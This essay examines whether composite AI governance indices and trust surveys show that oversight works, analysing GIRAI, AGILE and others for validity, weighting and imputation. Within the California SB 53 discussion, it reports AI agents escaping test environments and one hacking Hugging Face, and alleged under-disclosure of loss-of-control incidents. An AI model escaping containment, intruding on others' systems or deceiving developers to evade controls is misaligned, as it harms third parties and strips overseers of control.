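# Can composite indices and trust surveys tell us whether AI oversight is working?

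## What working oversight means and what the scores claim to measure

AI oversight consists of the laws, regulators, outside evaluators and company procedures meant to find and prevent harm from AI systems. Several kinds of organisation now try to measure it. Research institutes and consultancies rank countries on how they govern AI, campaign groups grade AI companies on safety, and pollsters ask the public whether it trusts the technology and its regulators. Governments, companies and journalists use the results to judge how well oversight is working.

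Whether oversight works depends on its effects. A country can have a strict law but nobody to enforce it, or a busy regulator that inspects the wrong things. Most scores cover only some of the steps between a law and its effects, so it helps to lay out all the steps before looking at any score.

### From a law to less harm

Oversight starts with inputs such as laws, budgets and trained staff. These make activities possible, such as inspections, tests of AI models and enforcement action. Activities are useful if they change what developers do, for instance by making them test a model sooner or delay its release, and those changes are useful if they lead to the intended outcome of less harm. Any of these steps can fail even when the one before it has succeeded.

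One form of AI oversight is requiring companies to report serious incidents. California enacted such a rule in September 2025 as part of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), its law on "frontier" models, meaning those trained with the most computing power. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority such as the police, according to the text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies check the companies' claims and use what they learn to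 inform later policy. The European Union's AI Act contains similar duties. The European Commission says the aims of one are early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. Another applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission has assured those providers that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

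The activity exists as well as the input. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidential reports. The law requires the office to review developers' reports and, from January 2027, to give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an outsider scoring California can see the statute and the portal but not the reports.

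On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state's position was that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law's definitions help explain this position. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only where this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had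 reached five customer datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that none of these events triggered the law. OpenAI had disclosed its incident voluntarily.

In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. A court has yet to weigh the allegation. If it is right, the count for one company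 depends heavily on the source. Public disclosures give 27 incidents and an investigation with subpoena powers gives more than 80, while the July intrusion, the best known of them, adds nothing to the count under the reporting rule.

After the incident, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, having lobbied against the bill a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who suspects that stricter rules would also hold back OpenAI's competitors. The reporting rule can hardly have caused these changes, since it never applied to the incident that prompted them. Someone who knew only that California had a reporting law and that a leading company had then tightened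 its safeguards would wrongly credit the law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations, not yet enacted, to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an emergency shutdown.

The outcome is the hardest part to observe. If the number of reported AI incidents doubles next year, that could mean more accidents, better detection or more honest companies, and we couldn't tell which from the number alone. Crime statistics have the same problem. Rachel Gisselquist, a political scientist, points out in *Evaluating governance indexes* (2013) that very weak rule-of-law institutions may deter people from reporting crimes, so a low official figure can be a symptom of bad policing. A low count of AI incidents may likewise be a symptom of bad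 oversight.

### Indices, scorecards and surveys

An indicator is a single scored item, such as whether a country has a binding law on AI transparency. A composite index combines many indicators into one score. According to the standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008), a composite should rest on an underlying model and capture something that no single indicator can, such as competitiveness or sustainability. Some indicators come from records such as statutes, budgets and lists of enforcement cases. Others are perception data, meaning judgements by experts, firms or citizens about how institutions perform. A trust survey gathers perception data by asking a sample of people how far they are willing to rely on AI systems or on the bodies that oversee them. Its results describe the people who answered and do not show whether the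 systems deserve their reliance.

Country indices are the largest group. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* reviews nine and sorts them by purpose. Some track how far a country develops and adopts AI, some track how it governs AI, and three do both. The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance, covers human rights, governance and capacity in 138 countries. The AI and Democratic Values Index, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, scores each country's policies on twelve questions, with a point for yes and half a point for partly. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index assesses how prepared governments are to use AI in public services, not how prepared they are to control it. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index averages digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation for 174 countries. Tortoise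 Media's Global AI Index ranks 83 countries on investment, innovation and implementation, while Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 and lets users adjust the weights. The newer AGILE Index, from a consortium of Chinese research institutions, scores more than 40 countries on 43 legal, institutional and societal indicators, according to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*.

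Fewer scorecards cover companies. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives AI developers letter grades. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose. The University of Melbourne and KPMG run a large international opinion survey on trust in AI. The Edelman Trust Barometer, also a survey, compares trust in business, government and other institutions, and the Pew Research Center has asked people whether they trust their government to regulate AI.

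Such figures can have real consequences. Gisselquist reports that the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses four of the six Worldwide Governance Indicators, a long-running set of World Bank composites, to help decide which countries qualify for its money. Campaigning organisations use indices to get press coverage, as Transparency International does with its Corruption Perceptions Index. Indices appeal to AI regulators partly because they lack anything better. The World Economic Forum says regulators rely on voluntary disclosures and inconsistent reporting standards, and can see little of what happens inside the systems they regulate. It also argues that an AI governance index is most useful for exposing gaps, such as one between a strong strategy document and weak enforcement, and that ranking countries matters less.

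Yet people mostly repeat the rank. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles et al., 2022) quotes the OECD's explanation that composites pack a great deal of information into a form a general audience can easily understand. The handbook describes a continuing dispute about whether this is useful. "Aggregators" believe that a bottom line captures something real and attracts the attention of the media and, through the media, of policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they consider any weighting arbitrary. The handbook takes no side but warns that a composite may hide serious failings in one dimension. For example, a country that scores 100 for its AI laws and 0 for enforcing them averages 50, the same as a country that scores 50 on both. The OECD, which publishes composites itself, concedes that users "easily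 and often" misread them when they cannot see how the scores were made.

### What a good measure has to do

Six tests separate a useful score from a misleading one, and ordinary instruments illustrate all of them.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. Gisselquist's example of poor construct validity is a proposal to judge secondary schools solely by their textbooks. In AI oversight, the usual danger is that a measure covers one step in the chain but is named after the whole, as when a count of statutes is labeled "governance".

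A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when the same thing is measured again or by someone else. An exam, for example, is reliable if two markers give the same script the same grade. A reliable measure can still be wrong. Gisselquist imagines several sources that agree exactly on the number of people in pre-trial detention in a country, when every one of them has counted only the capital city. Similarly, if news from a country is scarce, experts may agree perfectly in their ratings of its institutions because they are all relying on last year's impressions.

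Convergent validity is agreement between separate measures of the same thing, like two thermometers in one room. Agreement is weaker evidence when the measures can share an error, as two thermometers from a faulty batch can. Some of the sources behind the Worldwide Governance Indicators probably draw on one another, so they could share errors too.

A score should also be sensitive to real change, or it may start out accurate and become wrong. An indicator for "has an incident-reporting law" would have given California the same value before and after July 2026, even though a large gap in the law came to light in those months. Writers on indices also use "sensitivity" to mean how far a score shifts when its makers choose a different method. A good score has little sensitivity of this second kind.

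Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts results it was not built from. An entrance exam has it if candidates with high marks go on to do better work. An index can easily end up including the results it is meant to forecast. Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay, who created the Worldwide Governance Indicators, criticised the Ibrahim Index of African Governance for mixing development outcomes into its governance score, because any link from good governance to development could then be true by construction.

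The last test is how well a score resists gaming. Gaming means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. A school that drills its pupils on past papers may raise its results while teaching them little. Similarly, a government can adopt an AI strategy without a budget, and a company can publish a long safety policy that its engineers ignore.

### Gisselquist's ten questions

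Not everyone gives these tests equal importance. Gisselquist helped to build the first two editions of the Ibrahim Index, and out of that experience came a framework of ten questions for evaluating governance indices. Six of them are critical in Gisselquist's view:

- What exactly does the index measure?
- Does its working definition capture that concept?
- Are the underlying data reliable, valid and complete?
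- Can outsiders see the data and method, and repeat the calculation?
- How much do the results change under other data and design choices?
- Can the index answer the question its user has?

The other four get much of the attention in the literature, more than they deserve: whether an index captures governance in all its complexity, whether it behaves as theory predicts, how precise its values are, and whether its weights are "correct".

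It is surprising that Gisselquist treats weighting as a secondary problem, since non-aggregators consider it the main thing wrong with indices. Gisselquist argues that hardly any concept of governance is exact enough to determine the weights. The view that security matters most, for example, does not determine whether it should count for 30 per cent of the score or 60. Someone might even think that the whole score should be zero without security, which no set of weights in an average can express. Many index makers respond by weighting everything equally, but this only looks neutral. In the version of Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* that Gisselquist examined, political rights and civil liberties each made up half of the score. Political rights had three sub-categories and civil liberties had four, so each political rights sub-category counted for one sixth of the total (½ × ⅓) and each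 civil liberties sub-category for one eighth (½ × ¼). Freedom House gave no argument that fair elections matter more than free expression; they counted for more only because political rights had fewer sub-categories.

A better technique for choosing weights would not fix this, because there is no definition of freedom that specifies how its parts relate. That is why Gisselquist puts concept and content first. Many index makers skip this step and define "governance" as whatever their indicators add up to. The 2012 Ibrahim Index had 88 indicators, and nobody outside the project understands governance to be those 88 things. Unsuitable data can also undermine an index's content. Zimbabwe reported a literacy rate of 91.2 per cent for 2007, among the highest in Africa, but counted as literate anyone aged 15 or over who had completed at least grade three.

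Still, Gisselquist warns that a maker who picks the indicators and adjusts the weights can, at the extreme, produce almost any result, which is the reason for the question about other design choices. Gisselquist recommends showing how the results change under different weights rather than arguing about which weights are right. That seems sound for AI oversight, since Gisselquist allows that weighting may matter more in fields with developed causal theories and strong data, and AI oversight has neither.

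Gisselquist's low ranking of theory is harder to accept for AI oversight. Researchers often check a governance measure by testing whether it correlates with economic growth. Gisselquist objects that nobody knows whether good governance produces growth, and that a measure chosen because it fits a hypothesis is useless for testing it. By the same reasoning, a measure that disagrees with existing indices is not necessarily bad, since those indices have faults too. Both points apply to AI, where the effect of a reporting rule on harm is still unknown. But a minister who asks whether oversight is working is asking about that effect, and by Gisselquist's own sixth question an index must be able to answer what its user wants to know. An index of AI statutes could define its concept clearly, publish all its data and keep the same ranking under any reasonable weights without showing the minister whether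 fewer models are escaping their test environments. Predictive validity therefore belongs among the critical questions when an index is used to judge whether oversight is working.

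## What country indices count as AI governance

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) is meant to record both whether governments have AI rules and whether they apply them. Its formulas are public, so outsiders can trace how a law affects a country's score. The second edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), scored 135 countries and jurisdictions on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. GIRAI's concept of "responsible AI" comes largely from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It is broader than AI oversight, covering inclusion, jobs and the environment as well as protection from harm.

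The index is a grid. Its five rows, or dimensions, are subject areas: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and governments' own use of AI in public services. Its three columns, or pillars, are kinds of evidence:

- AI Policy has 17 indicators on what a government has written and done about topics such as human oversight, children's rights and public procurement.
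- CSO Engagement has five, on the work of civil society organisations (CSOs) such as campaign groups and unions, and on their access to policymaking.
- Enabling Conditions has 15, all borrowed from other datasets, among them the rule of law, cybersecurity, the price of phones and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources.

A 38th indicator lowers the final score of countries whose governments have used AI in ways that GIRAI classes as an unacceptable risk.

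Some of what country indices count has little to do with AI. Kosovo scores zero for AI Policy but 18.6 out of 100 overall, nearly all of it from Enabling Conditions. That puts it ahead of Uganda and Bolivia, which have at least some AI policy.

### From a law to a number

For each AI Policy topic, a researcher who knows the country looks for national documents on it, reads them in the original language, archives them and fills in a questionnaire. Reviewers then check the answers at several levels. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the answers are converted into points.

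A document can earn up to 16 points on a topic. Up to 12 are for the type of document, with a guideline worth 7 and a draft worth 1. It can earn up to one more point for each of four other features: applying across sectors, involving outsiders in the drafting, providing for implementation (for instance by naming a responsible body), and covering the topic's main themes. It loses a tenth of its points if it exempts defence and security. If it is the country's only document on the topic, it usually loses half for covering only the state or only private actors.

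The researcher then counts the initiatives the government has taken, giving 2 points each for up to three. The total, out of 22, is converted to a score out of 100.

A hypothetical law that gets full marks as a document but has never been applied would score 16 out of 22 points, or 73 out of 100. A hypothetical guideline that covers every theme and sector would get 9 points, plus another 6 if the government also ran three training programmes on the topic, for a total of 15 points, or 68 out of 100. The formula gives each initiative 2 points, whether it is a training course or an independent oversight body. After weighting, initiatives can contribute at most about 16 of a country's 100 points, and documents at most about 44.

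Peru published a binding decree on AI on 9 September 2025. It covers 13 of the 17 topics, more than any other country's rules in the Global South (GIRAI's term for developing economies). GIRAI stopped collecting evidence three weeks later, so Peru's points for the decree can reflect little except its text.

State and provincial laws don't count toward a country's score, because the researchers look only at national or federal documents and at international rules that bind the country. California's SB 53, which requires serious incidents to be reported, would add no points to the American score.

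### What GIRAI found

Countries average about 35 out of 100, from 4 for South Sudan to 75 for Norway. Adams and colleagues found that 128 of 135 governments had made some commitment, but they found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework on a topic. The figure was 66% in developed economies and 45% in the Global South.

That 55% is generous in one respect, since a single workshop is enough to count. In 70 countries the evidence included training courses or workshops. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body (another passage of the same report gives 29), and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. The number of countries with an oversight body is more useful for judging oversight than the average score. Action is also limited on transparency, which more countries cover than any other topic. Some kind of transparency framework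 exists in 58% of countries, but in 60% of those the researchers found no sign that the government had acted on it. Only 18% of countries require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

In another respect the 55% may be too harsh. GIRAI relies on public evidence, so a regulator that doesn't publicize its work looks the same as one that does nothing. In a foreword, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme warns against reading low implementation scores in developing countries simply as a lack of ambition, since many of these governments lack money, technical staff and bargaining power with suppliers.

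Adeleke and colleagues write that GIRAI "does not directly assess the effectiveness of these measures", and it does not measure the effects of AI systems on people either. Its formulas do not test whether protections reach the people most exposed to AI's harms, although Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, presents the index as such a test in another foreword. A government gets its 2 points for a complaints body even if the body handles no complaints.

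The part of GIRAI closest to an outcome measure is its deduction for unacceptable uses of AI, such as mass biometric surveillance or social scoring. The researchers found credible evidence of such uses in 35 countries, and the deduction ranges from 4% for one category of use to 10% for four or more. The deduction depends heavily on what journalists and campaigners can find out. The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, which Adams and colleagues cite as a notable example, but it receives the maximum deduction, which moves it from first place to fifth. Turkmenistan receives no deduction. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that openness may count against a country. They keep the indicator because the cases came from many different kinds of country, and because a government's duties include not harming people with its own AI.

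Counts of binding rules are also hard to interpret. Between the two editions, GIRAI recorded 76 cases in which a country's rules on a topic became enforceable. The EU's AI Act, along with other EU regulations, accounts for 51 of them because it applies in all 21 member states that GIRAI assessed. A test of whether binding rules reduce harm should treat those 51 cases as one body of law, since they succeed or fail together. The United States and Canada have binding rules on an average of 56% of topics, compared with 46% for Europe (including non-EU countries such as Belarus), even though neither has anything like the AI Act. This is probably partly because GIRAI counts a rule as binding even if it binds only government departments, as Canada's directive on automated decisions does.

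### What the other indices count

The Chinese AGILE Index also covers much more than rules. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on four pillars: their level of AI development, governance environment, governance instruments, and governance effectiveness. Its guiding principle is that governance should match development, but AI development itself adds to the total score, so a country gains points for patents and supercomputers even if its oversight falls further behind.

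Most of the instruments pillar consists of yes-or-no questions. A country scores 100 if it has a national AI strategy and 0 if it doesn't. All 40 countries have one, so this indicator no longer distinguishes between them. A country with a general AI law in force scores 100 and one with a published draft scores 50. State and provincial laws again don't count.

The effectiveness pillar has the name closest to the question of whether oversight works. It includes school mathematics scores, Google searches about AI, surveys of public attitudes, the ratio of men to women among AI researchers, older people's internet use, the number of open models a country has released, and papers published on AI governance. None of these shows whether a rule changed what a developer did. High-income countries average 43 on this pillar and middle-income countries 46, a difference that Zeng and colleagues attribute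 partly to greater public acceptance of AI in the middle-income group. Public acceptance therefore raises a country's score for effective governance, even if people accept AI because they haven't been told about the risks.

The other three indices are broader or have a different focus. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) treats the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index as a measure of how well a society could cope with disruption from AI. According to Adeleke and colleagues, the OECD.AI Index tracks how far countries have implemented the OECD's AI recommendation. The AI and Democratic Values Index (listed in the table as CAIDP, its maker's initials) compares national policies and practices with democratic values and international agreements.

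The table places the main things that each index counts along the chain from inputs to outcomes.

| Index | Inputs | Activities | What developers do | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI | Laws, strategies, guidelines; rule of law, skills, infrastructure | Training, audits, oversight bodies; civil society work | – | Governments' own unacceptable uses of AI |
| AGILE | Strategies, laws, governance bodies; computing power, researchers | International meetings, standards work | Release of open models | Recorded AI incidents; public attitudes |
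| CAIDP | National policies, international commitments | Some national practices | – | – |
| OECD.AI | Policy environment, infrastructure, research, skills | International cooperation | – | – |
| IMF | Digital infrastructure, skills, regulation | – | Innovation in general | – |

The column for developers is nearly empty, and none of its entries concern safety. GIRAI deliberately excludes the conduct of AI companies because it is an index of governments. That scope is reasonable, but it means the index can't show whether oversight works, since that depends on what companies do.

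Very few of the indicators concern frontier AI safety, meaning the risks from the most capable models. Only one of GIRAI's 38 indicators comes close. It is called "Safety and Security" and covers rules on the robustness, reliability and security of all kinds of AI systems. About 30 countries gained a framework on this topic between the two editions. Adams and colleagues have mixed views of that increase because they think governments treat safety too much as a technical problem and neglect harms such as surveillance and online abuse. Two indicators in AGILE's instruments and effectiveness pillars also come close to frontier safety. One records a country's participation in nine international agreements and meetings, including the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes. The other counts research papers on AI safety and security. The IMF and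 OECD.AI indices have no heading for safety, and CAIDP assesses countries against democratic values.

No indicator in GIRAI or in those two AGILE pillars records whether anyone independent tests frontier models before release, or whether a government could stop a release. When an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in July 2026, the incident could have directly changed only one figure in these indices, AGILE's count of AI incidents, as one entry among several thousand.

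### First in one index and 27th in another

The United States ranks 1st in Oxford Insights' 2025 Government AI Readiness Index and 27th in GIRAI. China ranks 8th and 42nd. (China was 23rd in Oxford's 2024 edition, under an older method.) These rankings are compatible because Oxford's index is about a government's readiness to use AI, while GIRAI is about protecting people's rights. A government can be well prepared to use AI and still offer its citizens little protection from it. The way GIRAI's ranks are calculated doesn't explain the gap, since none of the recalculations that Adeleke and colleagues report for its rank intervals puts the United States above 21st.

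Ranks can mislead within a single index too, because a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean better AI rules. The United States ranks 15 places above China in GIRAI, but the two are almost level on AI Policy, at 51.1 and 50.9. Before deductions, about four fifths of the gap between their overall scores comes from Enabling Conditions, where the United States scores 73.0 and China 48.5. Its indicators include democracy, the rule of law and access to public information. These may well affect whether AI rules work, but they describe the country as a whole.

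Convergent validity therefore needs a more careful test than comparing ranks. Levy Yeyati calculated correlations between indices, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average across five indices (Oxford's, the IMF's, Tortoise's, Stanford's and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit) was 0.47. Adding AGILE and the first edition of GIRAI lowered it to 0.33. Levy Yeyati gives several reasons why the indices differ: their makers define readiness differently, measure what is easy to measure, use data from different years, apply one standard to rich and poor countries alike, and build in their own view of what a good AI future looks like.

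Those averages include pairs of indices that nobody would expect to agree. GIRAI has a correlation of −0.44 with Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which rewards research output and notable models, but neither is necessarily wrong. Comparing only the parts of each index that deal with governance is fairer, and the paper's appendix makes this possible. GIRAI's score for government frameworks has a correlation of 0.76 with Oxford's score for governance and ethics and 0.73 with the IMF's score for regulation and ethics. The Oxford and IMF scores have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. AGILE is the outlier, since GIRAI's frameworks score has a correlation of only 0.27 with its instruments pillar and 0.04 with its effectiveness pillar. AGILE covers fewer countries, none of them low-income, which may have lowered these figures.

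So three of the four indices agree fairly well about governance. This is more encouraging than the paper's headline, but it is hard to say how much more, because they could agree for the wrong reasons. Income per head, together with an adjustment for Latin America and the Caribbean, accounts for 43% of the variation in the IMF's overall scores, 39% in Oxford's and 36% in GIRAI's, so their agreement probably reflects national wealth in part. GIRAI's first edition also adjusted its pillar scores for general national conditions, which may have brought them closer to the others. Indices can also use the same data. The current GIRAI and AGILE both use the Worldwide Governance Indicators and the Global Cybersecurity Index, so any error in those sources affects both.

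There are also signs of measurement error. The parts of these indices that cover innovation and research have an average correlation of only 0.58, although they are meant to measure similar things. AGILE ranks China first with 70.1 points and the United States second with 69.9. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall from first place to the repeal of a 2023 executive order on AI, which left the country drafting new general legislation and lowered its score. Yet in their scoring rules they still list the United States as an example of a country that gets full marks for having a general AI law in force. The two countries are only 0.2 points apart, so an error on one indicator could decide which comes first.

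GIRAI has a similar problem over time. The United States fell from 5th in its first edition to 27th in its second, and that 22-place drop is nearly as large as the gap between the country's current ranks in Oxford's index and GIRAI. American policy changed between the editions, but so did GIRAI's method, so the drop alone doesn't show that American AI governance collapsed. Adeleke and colleagues warn against comparing overall scores across editions because the method changed, and they offer comparisons of single indicators instead.

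Levy Yeyati finds that many indices overlook work documented only in languages such as Spanish or Portuguese. GIRAI does better because its researchers read sources in their original language, though they still cannot score what a government never publishes.

### The case for counting rules

Counting documents, which these indices are criticised for, makes their scores easier to check. Anyone can open the archived document, read the relevant article and dispute the score, which is much harder when the score rests on an expert's impression that enforcement is "strong". GIRAI's researchers must back every coding decision with a public source, and the country-level data are free to download. This openness is a strength on Gisselquist's tests of reliable data and repeatable calculation.

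They also argue that written rules come first. Adams and colleagues say that frameworks need institutions to protect people, and that institutions need binding law to be effective. An inspector needs the legal power to inspect, and a court can uphold a citizen's right only if that right exists. If that is correct, recording which countries have the rules is a sensible first step in a young field, as long as people recognise that more steps are needed.

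If rules are necessary for oversight but do not guarantee it, a very low score is more informative than a high one. A country with no rules on AI incidents probably has no regulator investigating them, but a country with such rules may not have one either. Yet indices draw most attention to the highest-ranked countries, where scores are least informative about whether oversight works.

Even low scores need careful interpretation, because AI-specific rules are not always necessary. California's case against OpenAI, for example, rests on older, general laws. Index makers have trouble scoring such laws. Zeng and colleagues leave out ordinary data protection laws unless there is clear evidence that they apply to AI. Adams and colleagues accept general laws on online abuse only where someone has demonstrably applied them to AI. Both rules are sensible, because without them every country with a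 criminal code would score. But a country with strong courts and broad consumer law may be better protected than its AI score suggests.

GIRAI's evidence is more useful than its ranks for judging whether oversight is working. It identifies 28 or 29 countries with an independent oversight body, and a researcher could then ask each body how many systems it has examined and what changed afterwards.

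## How indicators are combined into scores and ranks

GIRAI's researchers assessed 68,138 data points for the 2026 edition. To rank countries, Adeleke and colleagues put the indicators on a common scale, fill in missing data, take weighted averages, apply the deduction for unacceptable uses of AI and sort countries by the result. Other index makers do much the same. Most of these steps can be done in several defensible ways, and the choice can greatly change a country's rank.

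### One scale for everything

Normalisation puts indicators with different units on a common scale. Nobody can average a percentage of low-carbon electricity with a points score for AI laws until both run from, say, 0 to 100. The usual method is called min-max:

score = 100 × (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

If a high value is bad, as with violence, the maker subtracts the result from 100.

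The minimum and maximum in the formula can be either the lowest and highest values in the sample or the lowest and highest possible values. GIRAI uses both kinds. For the 17 AI Policy indicators, it uses 0 and 22 points, the most the scoring rules allow, so a score of 100 means that a country earned every available point. For the 15 indicators taken from other datasets, it uses the worst and best values among the 135 countries, so 100 means only that no other country did better.

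Suppose three countries have values of 10, 20 and 60. Min-max scaling converts these to scores of 0, 20 and 100. If a fourth country joins with a value of 110, the first three scores become 0, 10 and 50, although those countries' values haven't changed. Another country's improvement can lower a country's score on a borrowed indicator in the same way, but not its AI Policy score.

Limits taken from the sample also stretch each indicator over the full range from 0 to 100, however similar the countries are, whereas fixed limits can leave part of the range unused. If few countries earn more than half of the 22 points, the AI Policy scores bunch at the lower end, and the borrowed indicators then separate countries more than their weights suggest.

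### Filling the gaps

The datasets GIRAI takes from other sources cover 96% of its countries on average, but the figures on labour rights and on access to public information cover only 116 of 135. Adeleke and colleagues replace missing data with estimates, which is called imputation. They use a figure from an earlier year in the same source if there is one, and otherwise the average for countries in the same region and income group.

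This is a reasonable guess, but it makes a country look like its neighbours. Kosovo gets nearly all its points from the borrowed indicators but lacks seven of the 15 figures, so its rank above Uganda and Bolivia depends partly on old figures or on other countries' data. GIRAI's statistical audit compared the ranks with and without imputation. Palestine, which lacks eight figures, and Antigua and Barbuda, which lacks five, moved by ten places or more, and the auditors could not rule out that the imputation method influenced their results.

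Skipping imputation still implies a value for the missing indicator. Adeleke and colleagues point out that dropping an indicator from an average has the same effect as filling it with the average of the country's other indicators in that group.

GIRAI treats gaps in its own survey differently. If the researchers find no public document on a topic, the country gets 0 for documents, whereas the same lack of information in another pillar gives it the average for its peers.

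In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani (2025) scores AI developers on how far the people affected by their systems can influence them. To show the uncertainty from missing information, this AI Pluralism Index gives each developer three scores: one counts unknown items as 0, one leaves them out and one counts them as 1. A developer with known scores on six out of ten equally weighted items, averaging 0.5, would get 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For procurement and safety-critical decisions, Mushkani recommends using the lowest score, which gives no credit for anything a developer hasn't documented.

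A second remedy is to record whether a rule is absent or unknown, since a 0 in GIRAI can mean either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) records a confirmed absence as a finding in its dataset.

### Where the weights come from

The pillar weights in GIRAI are 60% for AI policy, 10% for civil society and 30% for enabling conditions. They go back to the first edition, when the core team divided 100 points among the pillars according to their relevance to responsible AI, their relevance to policy and the quality of their data. The team gave 80 points to what governments do and 20 to other actors. Civil society now gets 10, partly because the data on it are patchy, and Adeleke and colleagues want to raise its weight as the data improve. The 10% therefore reflects both the team's view of how much campaign groups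 and unions matter and its view of how well GIRAI can measure them. The 60% rests on an assumption that government policy is the main driver of responsible AI. That may be true, but it can't be tested with GIRAI's data, which don't measure what the policies achieve.

Further down, the weights follow from the layout of GIRAI's grid. Its five dimensions count equally, and the indicators in each cell split that cell's weight equally, so an indicator counts for more when there are fewer others in its cell, as in Freedom House's index. Rules on human oversight of AI share a cell with three other topics and make up 3% of the total (0.6 × ⅕ × ¼). Rules on AI literacy share theirs with two and make up 4%. The percentage of electricity from low-carbon sources shares a cell only with the rule of law and also makes up 3% (0.3 × ⅕ × ½). A country with the highest percentage of low-carbon electricity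 in the sample and no rules on human oversight therefore gets the same credit from these two indicators as a country with the lowest percentage and perfect rules.

The economist Martin Ravallion discusses this kind of trade-off in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2012). He uses "mashup index" to mean a composite whose makers have little guidance from theory or practice, and so are free to set many of its parameters. Gross domestic product is also a composite, but economists have a reason for adding up cars and haircuts at market prices. There is no similar basis for deciding how much hydropower should count relative to human oversight. Ravallion objects that the makers of mashups pay too little attention to the trade-offs they build in, which leaves readers unsure what a score means.

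GIRAI is more transparent than many indices because anyone can use its published formulas to work out how large a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. But I doubt many readers would accept this particular trade-off.

 The audit found a correlation of only 0.14 between low-carbon electricity and the rule of law, so their average describes nothing in particular.

### Why a weight is not the same as influence

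An indicator's weight is the number of points a country's overall score gains when its score on that indicator rises by one point and everything else stays the same. The indicator's effect on the ranking also depends on how much countries differ on it and whether the countries that do well on it also do well on the others. AGILE's question about national AI strategies has a weight but doesn't affect the ranking, because every country gets full marks. GIRAI's enabling conditions account for only 30% of the weight but most of the gap between the United States and China.

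Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli developed a way to measure this in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013). They define an indicator's influence, or "main effect", as the fraction by which the variance (spread) of the final scores would shrink, on average, among countries with the same value on that indicator. If the indicator and the final score are linearly related, this fraction is the square of their correlation. In six composites, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, they found that influence often differed greatly from the declared weights. Adjusting the weights doesn't always help, because when indicators are correlated with one another, there may be no set of positive weights that gives each one its intended influence.

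GIRAI gives equal weights to rules on fairness and rules on AI's environmental impact within the same dimension, but in its audit their correlations with the dimension's score are 0.93 and 0.70. Squaring these gives 0.86 and 0.49 (the two shares overlap, so they needn't add up to 1), so fairness has almost twice the influence on Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli's measure. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that they could have given fairness less weight and environmental impact more, but they kept equal weights because these are simpler and easier to communicate.

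Another way to test influence is to drop one indicator at a time and see how far the ranks move. The largest effect is a combined shift of 34 places, which is small for 135 countries, and it comes from dropping low-carbon electricity, an indicator that has nothing to do with AI.

### What an average lets a country make up for

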